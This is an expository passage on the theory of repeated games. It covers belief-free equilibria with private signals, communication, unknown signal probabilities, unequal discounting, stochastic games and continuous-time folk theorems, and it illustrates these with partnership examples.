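The results so far assume that players condition their play only on public signals, know how their actions affect those signals, discount at the same rate and play the same stage game in every period. Dropping any of these assumptions changes what a continuation payoff can be, so the definition of a self-generating set or the constraints of the score program must change.

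### Acting on private memory

Public strategies exclude no pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes, but they can reduce the payoffs attainable when players randomize. In the earlier partnership whose signal is good with probability 0.9 if both partners work, 0.8 if one works and 0.1 if neither does, public strategies give the partners at most about 1.04 each. A bad signal is weak evidence of shirking when both are meant to work, because one partner's shirking raises its probability only from 0.1 to 0.2.

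A partner who has just shirked can judge the other much better. For that partner, a bad signal has probability 0.2 if the other worked and 0.9 if the other shirked too. Suppose that δ = 0.99 and that each partner is always in one of two modes, which the other cannot observe:

| Mode | Action | Change of mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Work with probability 0.99 | After shirking and seeing a bad signal, switch to punishing with probability 0.936 |
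| Punishing | Shirk | After a good signal, return to cooperating with probability 0.0094 |

A cooperative partner who worked ignores the signal. Both partners start in the cooperative mode.

The chance that a cooperative partner 1 shirks and then sees a bad signal is 0.002 if partner 2 works and 0.009 if partner 2 shirks. When this happens, the risk of punishment lowers partner 2's expected payoff by about 143, in units of one period's payoff. Partner 2 therefore gets 1.97 − 0.286 = 1.684 from working and 2.97 − 1.286 = 1.684 from shirking. When partner 1 is punishing, both actions give partner 2 a payoff of 0.143, because working makes a return to cooperation more likely. Partner 2 is thus always indifferent between working and shirking, and doesn't need to know partner 1's mode. The same holds with the roles reversed, so the strategies form an equilibrium in which each partner gets 1.684.

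These strategies belong to a class that Michihiro Kandori and Ichiro Obara studied in 2003. In *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2004), Ely, Hörner and Olszewski point out that such gains are possible when the discount factor is fixed or the signal is not informative enough. When the signal is rich enough for the folk theorem, patient players can reach all sequential equilibrium payoffs with public strategies.

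### When the signals themselves are private

The calculation for partner 2 used only the probabilities of the signal that partner 1 sees. The same strategies therefore still work if each partner sees a separate, private signal with these probabilities. This is unusual, because most equilibrium constructions fail when signals become private.

Suppose the partners use the trigger strategies of version A, and each sees an independent draw of the project's signal. If both work in the first period, partner 1 believes with probability 0.9 that partner 2 saw a good signal, whether his own signal was good or bad. He therefore faces the same decision after either signal. Under the trigger strategy, he works after a good signal and shirks after a bad one, and both choices can be optimal only if he is exactly indifferent between working and shirking.

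In general, players with private signals enter the next period with different information about what the others will do. Their continuation strategies need not form an equilibrium of the original game, so one can no longer draw continuation payoffs from E(δ). To find a best reply, a player must form beliefs about the other players' entire private histories. George Stigler's 1964 model of secret price cuts has this structure, since each firm's prices and sales are private.

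Ely and colleagues avoid the problem in two-player games by restricting attention to belief-free equilibria, in which each player's continuation strategy after every history is a best reply whatever private history the opponent has had. A regime specifies which actions are optimal for each player in a given period. Under the example's regime, working and shirking are always both optimal for both partners.

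The modified form of self-generation is called strong self-generation. For a fixed regime, player j must choose a mixed action αⱼ from the regime's actions, and promise player i a continuation payoff wᵢ(aⱼ, σⱼ) that depends only on j's own action and private signal σⱼ. These must satisfy

vᵢ ≥ (1 − δ) uᵢ(aᵢ, αⱼ) + δ Σ αⱼ(aⱼ) p(σⱼ|aᵢ, aⱼ) wᵢ(aⱼ, σⱼ) for every action aᵢ,

with equality for every action aᵢ in the regime. The sum runs over j's actions and signals, and the promises must lie between the lowest and highest payoffs in player i's part of the set. If a public random draw selects the regime in each period, the condition applies to the average over regimes.

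Player j alone controls player i's continuation payoff, so each player's payoff can be high or low whatever the other's is, and the payoff set is a rectangle. Ely and colleagues prove that every payoff vector in a strongly self-generating set is a belief-free equilibrium payoff, and that for any given distribution of regimes, the set of these equilibrium payoffs is itself strongly self-generating. Two modes per player are always enough, by a version of the bang-bang property.

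For patient players, a linear program again gives the limit set of payoffs. Player i's highest payoff under a regime comes from letting j fine i, and the lowest comes from letting j give i bonuses. In the example, the expected fines lower i's payoff by at least 0.2/(0.9 − 0.2) = 2/7, and the expected bonuses raise it by at least 0.1/(0.8 − 0.1) = 1/7. Patient partners can therefore attain any pair of payoffs strictly between 1/7 and 12/7. With several regimes, the program averages the upper limits and the lower limits over a distribution of regimes. Each distribution gives a rectangle of payoffs, and the limit set is the union of these rectangles. This result holds if some distribution puts both players' upper limits above their lower ones.

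In 2002, Michele Piccione and, separately, Ely and Juuso Välimäki used strategies like these to prove a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with nearly perfect private signals. The prisoner's dilemma seems to be exceptional, because Ely and colleagues find that in most other games belief-free equilibria do not support all of V*, even as the noise disappears. Takuo Sugaya proved a general folk theorem for private signals in 2022, using far more complicated strategies in which beliefs matter.

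### Restoring public information with messages

Players can recover the original recursion by communicating. Suppose that in each period they act, see their private signals and then simultaneously send public messages. The list of messages replaces the public signal y. If strategies depend only on past messages, everyone knows which continuation comes next, and self-generation works as before, except that players may now also lie about what they saw.

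Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima solved this problem in 1998 by making each player's future payoff independent of that player's message. With three partners, for example, partner 3's report can determine a transfer between partners 1 and 2. Partner 3 gains nothing by lying, since the transfer doesn't affect partner 3's payoff. Kandori and Matsushima's folk theorem requires that, for any two players, the other players' signals reveal a deviation by either one and which of them deviated.

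Truthful players are then indifferent between telling the truth and lying, so a small change in their payoffs could make them lie. McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2024), in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*, therefore require every deviation to cost the deviator at least a fixed amount η, in units of one period's payoff. The only exceptions are changes of message that have no effect on future payoffs. In the score program, the incentive constraints become

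uᵢ(a) + E[xᵢ | a, ρ] − η ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) + E[xᵢ | deviation to aᵢ′ and ρᵢ′],

where ρᵢ is player i's rule for turning a private signal into a message, ρ is the list of everyone's rules and the payments x depend on the messages. Players may use only pure actions, because randomizing requires indifference.

The intersection of the half-spaces again contains all equilibrium payoffs at every δ, and if it has an interior, the set of equilibrium payoffs converges to it as δ approaches 1. The margin η can raise the lowest payoff to which others can hold a player. In the partnership game, shirking is better than working by exactly 1 in a single period, so this payoff is still 0 for η up to 1. With η = 2, a punished partner needs a further bonus to make shirking better by 2, and no such equilibrium gives either partner less than 1.

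The folk theorem of McLean and colleagues holds η fixed while δ tends to 1. It covers payoffs down to the pure-action minmax under the following conditions:

- Any deviation that leaves the distribution of messages unchanged must cost at least η today.
- If deviations by two players have proportional effects on the messages, both deviations must cost at least η today.
- Each player's best and minmax profiles must give that player a strict incentive of at least η in the stage game, and the others' deviations from these profiles must be detectable without that player's message.

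Kandori and Matsushima had also described a way to make truth-telling strictly optimal, but its strict incentives vanish in the limit for payoffs near the minmax.

In Benso (2025), *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, players observe only their neighbours' actions and can send messages only to their neighbours. News of a deviation must reach everyone even if someone lies when passing it on. A folk theorem holds for all payoff functions with a full-dimensional V* if and only if the network stays connected after any one player is removed. Otherwise, some player is the only link between two parts of the network and can block or falsify the news.

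### Unknown signal probabilities

Partners may know that effort helps without knowing how much. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, assume that an unobserved state ω, drawn once at the start, determines the signal probabilities, the payoffs or both. Because each player observes only their own actions, players may draw different conclusions about ω from the same public signals.

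Here too, the solution is to make beliefs irrelevant. In a perfect public ex post equilibrium, the players use public strategies that would still be a perfect public equilibrium if they knew the state, whatever it was. A payoff vector now has one entry for each player in each state. A decomposition uses the same actions in every state and must satisfy the accounting identity and the incentive constraints in each one. With these changes, the theorem on self-generating sets still holds.

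The score program also covers all states at once. A direction has a weight λᵢ(ω) for each player in each state, and the constraint on continuation payoffs adds up across both:

Σ λᵢ(ω) wᵢ(ω, y) ≤ Σ λᵢ(ω) vᵢ(ω) for every signal y.

This makes it possible to move value between states. Suppose two players can coordinate on L or R. L gives each player 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, while R gives each player 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. Neither player can gain by deviating from either arrangement. A public signal indicates the wrong state with probability 0.04. The players choose L in the first period, then play L forever if the first signal indicated state 1 and R forever if it indicated state 2. If they are patient, each gets about 1.96 in both states.

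Always playing L or always playing R gives a player payoffs that add up to 3 across the two states, compared with 3.92 here. The payoffs from each continuation also add up to 3, but in each state the continuation that is better for the player is much more likely. A score can therefore exceed the weighted payoff of every stage-game profile, which is impossible when players know the signal probabilities.

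The corresponding rank condition is statewise full rank. For two different states, the matrix formed by stacking player i's signal distributions in one state on player j's in the other must have rank |Aᵢ| + |Aⱼ|, where j may be the same player as i. Players can then infer the state from the signal even if i deviates in the first state or j in the second. Under this condition and individual full rank, the score is infinite in any direction with weights on both states, because players can transfer unlimited value between the states. These directions therefore exclude no payoffs, and each remaining direction has weights on only one state.

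The folk theorem requires every pure profile to have individual full rank and, for each combination of players and states, some profile to satisfy the pairwise or statewise condition. If V* also has an interior in every state, patient players can approximate any payoffs chosen from V* for each state, as if they had known the state from the start.

Knowing that a long record of signals would reveal the state is not enough. In one of Fudenberg and Yamamoto's partnership games, partner 2's effort affects the signal only a fraction as much in the bad state as in the good one. If that fraction is one half, for example, partner 2 can shirk half the time in the good state and produce the same distribution of signals as working would in the bad state.

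One direction puts equal weight on partner 1's payoff in the good state and partner 2's payoff in the bad state. If shirking gains partner 2 a payoff of 1 in the bad state, then to deter it, partner 2's expected payment there must be at least 1 higher from working than from shirking. Under the good state's probabilities, the same payments give a difference of at least 2. When partner 2 works, these payments therefore average at least 1 more under the good state's probabilities than under the bad state's. Partner 1's payments in the good state must offset them signal by signal, so the score of joint effort is at least 1 below its stage-game value.

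No other profile reaches that value, so no equilibrium of this kind gives both partners the payoffs from joint effort in both states. The folk theorem would hold if the partners knew the state. It also holds, for payoffs above the stage-game equilibrium, in a related game where they don't know whose effort has which effect. Three possible signals are enough for that result, although statewise full rank would require four.

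### Players who are not equally patient

When discount factors differ, players can trade over time. Suppose partner 1 discounts the future at twice partner 2's rate. They play SE, which gives (3, −1), until the remaining future has a weight of 1/2 for partner 2 and therefore 1/4 for partner 1. Then they play EE forever. Their average payoffs are

partner 1: (3/4) · 3 + (1/4) · 2 = 2.75, and partner 2: (1/2) · (−1) + (1/2) · 2 = 0.5.

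With equal discounting, partner 1 could get at most 2.5 when partner 2 gets 0.5. The relevant feasible set is therefore larger than V*. It consists of the payoffs from all sequences of action profiles, including jointly randomized ones, along which no player's continuation payoff ever falls below the minmax. In the example, partner 2 accepts early losses because partner 2's continuation payoff rises from 0.5 to 2.

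Sugaya (2015), in *Characterizing the limit set of perfect and public equilibrium payoffs*, adapts the score program by setting δᵢ = 1/(1 + rᵢε) and letting ε tend to 0. All players become patient, but their relative impatience rᵢ stays fixed. The change from vᵢ to wᵢ(y) is now rᵢε · xᵢ(y), so the constraint on payments becomes

λ₁r₁x₁(y) + … + λ_N r_N x_N(y) ≤ 0 for every signal y.

This constraint alone would make some scores infinite. If partner 1 is twice as impatient, a payment of −1 to partner 1 and 2 to partner 2 after every signal satisfies it in the direction (1, 1). These payments raise the partners' total by 1, and scaling them up raises it without limit. Sugaya therefore also requires v to lie in a candidate set W. Given W, the half-spaces define a new set, and the bound on equilibrium payoffs is the largest set that this procedure leaves unchanged.

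The folk theorem uses the usual conditions: every pure profile has pairwise full rank, each player has a minmax profile with individual full rank for the others, and V* has full dimension. Under these conditions, the limit of the equilibrium payoffs is the limit of the larger feasible set.

With observed actions, differences in patience can make up for a payoff set with too few dimensions. Players who receive the same payoff each period may still prefer to receive it at different times, so the other players can reward one of them more than another. Guéron, Lamadon and Thomas used this in 2011 to prove a folk theorem for the three-player game with identical payoffs, where the folk theorem fails under equal discounting. According to Sugaya, it is an open question whether the dimension condition is also unnecessary when signals are noisy.

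### Games that change over time

In a stochastic game, where everyone observes the changing state, the original constraint on payments is too strict, since continuation payoffs can rise simply because the state improves.

Suppose a partnership earns 4 per period in a boom and 2 in a slump, and the market switches with probability 0.1 each period. Very patient partners expect an average of about 3 from either starting point. To get this figure from one period's accounts, one can charge 10 when a boom ends and pay 10 when a slump ends:

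boom: 4 − 0.1 · 10 = 3, and slump: 2 + 0.1 · 10 = 3.

The payment of 10 violates the rule that no payment may have positive weighted value, but it only returns what the partners lost when the slump began.

The program of Hörner and colleagues therefore requires that the λ-weighted payments over any cycle of states add up to at most zero, whatever signals occur along the way. With only one state, this is the original constraint. If the initial state stops mattering as δ tends to 1 and the resulting intersection of half-spaces has an interior, that intersection is the limit of the set of equilibrium payoffs. Rank conditions for each state again lead to a folk theorem. Prajit Dutta had proved one for observed actions in 1995, and a 2011 article by Fudenberg and Yamamoto also covers noisy signals.

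In *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, Pęski and Wiseman (2015) make the periods shorter while keeping the yearly discount rate and the rate at which states change fixed. They define feasible and individually rational payoffs for this setting and prove a folk theorem with imperfect monitoring. The equilibrium payoffs typically depend on the initial state. If the discount rate and the switching rate in the partnership example are both 0.1 per year, partners who start in a boom put weight 2/3 on booms and average 3.33, while those who start in a slump average 2.67, however short the periods are.

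### Continuous time

Bernard and Frei (2016), in *The folk theorem with imperfect public information in continuous time*, remove periods altogether. Players observe a signal Y that follows a Brownian motion whose drift μ(α) depends on their actions. Instead of a continuation payoff for each signal, each player has a sensitivity βᵢ, which measures how strongly the player's continuation payoff responds to unexpected movements in Y. The sensitivities enforce α if player i's action maximizes

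uᵢ(aᵢ, α₋ᵢ) + βᵢ · μ(aᵢ, α₋ᵢ).

The accounting identity becomes a stochastic differential equation for the continuation payoffs W. Leaving out public randomization, it is

dW = r(W − u(α))dt + rβ(dY − μ(α)dt),

where r is the discount rate. A set is self-generating if, from every point in it, the players can find enforceable strategies for which W never leaves the set.

At the boundary of the set, the random part of W's movement must be tangent to the boundary, or W would leave the set immediately. This is the continuous-time form of orthogonal enforcement. Random movement along a curved boundary also pushes W outward at a rate proportional to r², while today's payoff pulls it inward at a rate proportional to r, so the inward pull is stronger when r is small.

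In version B, suppose each partner has a separate Brownian signal with standard deviation σ per unit of time, and effort raises the drift of the partner's own signal by m. In the direction (1, 1), a sensitivity of 1/m to one's own signal exactly offsets the gain of 1 from shirking, and the other partner's sensitivity to that signal is −1/m. On the disc with centre (1.2, 1.2) and radius 0.5, the inward pull at (1.554, 1.554) is 0.631r and the outward push is 4r²σ²/m². The inward pull is at least as large as the outward push if r ≤ 0.158m²/σ².

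Patience and signal precision appear here only in combination, and Bernard and Frei prove the same for the whole equilibrium set. Dividing the discount rate by four has the same effect on payoffs as doubling m/σ, because the partners can then follow the same strategies at a quarter of the speed and collect four times as many observations before each decision.

Their folk theorem covers any number of players. Each pure profile must have individual full rank, and for each pair of players some profile must have pairwise full rank. These rank conditions are now defined by how deviations affect the drift. The theorem also adds two conditions. For each player, some profile that gives that player the highest payoff must either be pairwise identifiable or make the player's action the unique best reply. Each player must also have a unique best reply when the others minmax that player. Then, for any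 smooth set strictly inside V* with a twice-differentiable boundary, every payoff in the set is an equilibrium payoff once r is low enough.

The extra conditions concern directions close to those that weight a single player. In discrete time, continuation payoffs jump to new points, and the players can choose new incentives at each one. In continuous time, continuation payoffs move continuously along the boundary, so the incentives at one point must also work, with small adjustments, at all nearby points. As the direction approaches the one that weights only player i, offsetting a change in i's continuation payoff may require ever larger changes in the other players' continuation payoffs. If i's action is the unique best reply, it remains so after small changes in i's continuation payoff, and the changes for the other players can stay bounded.
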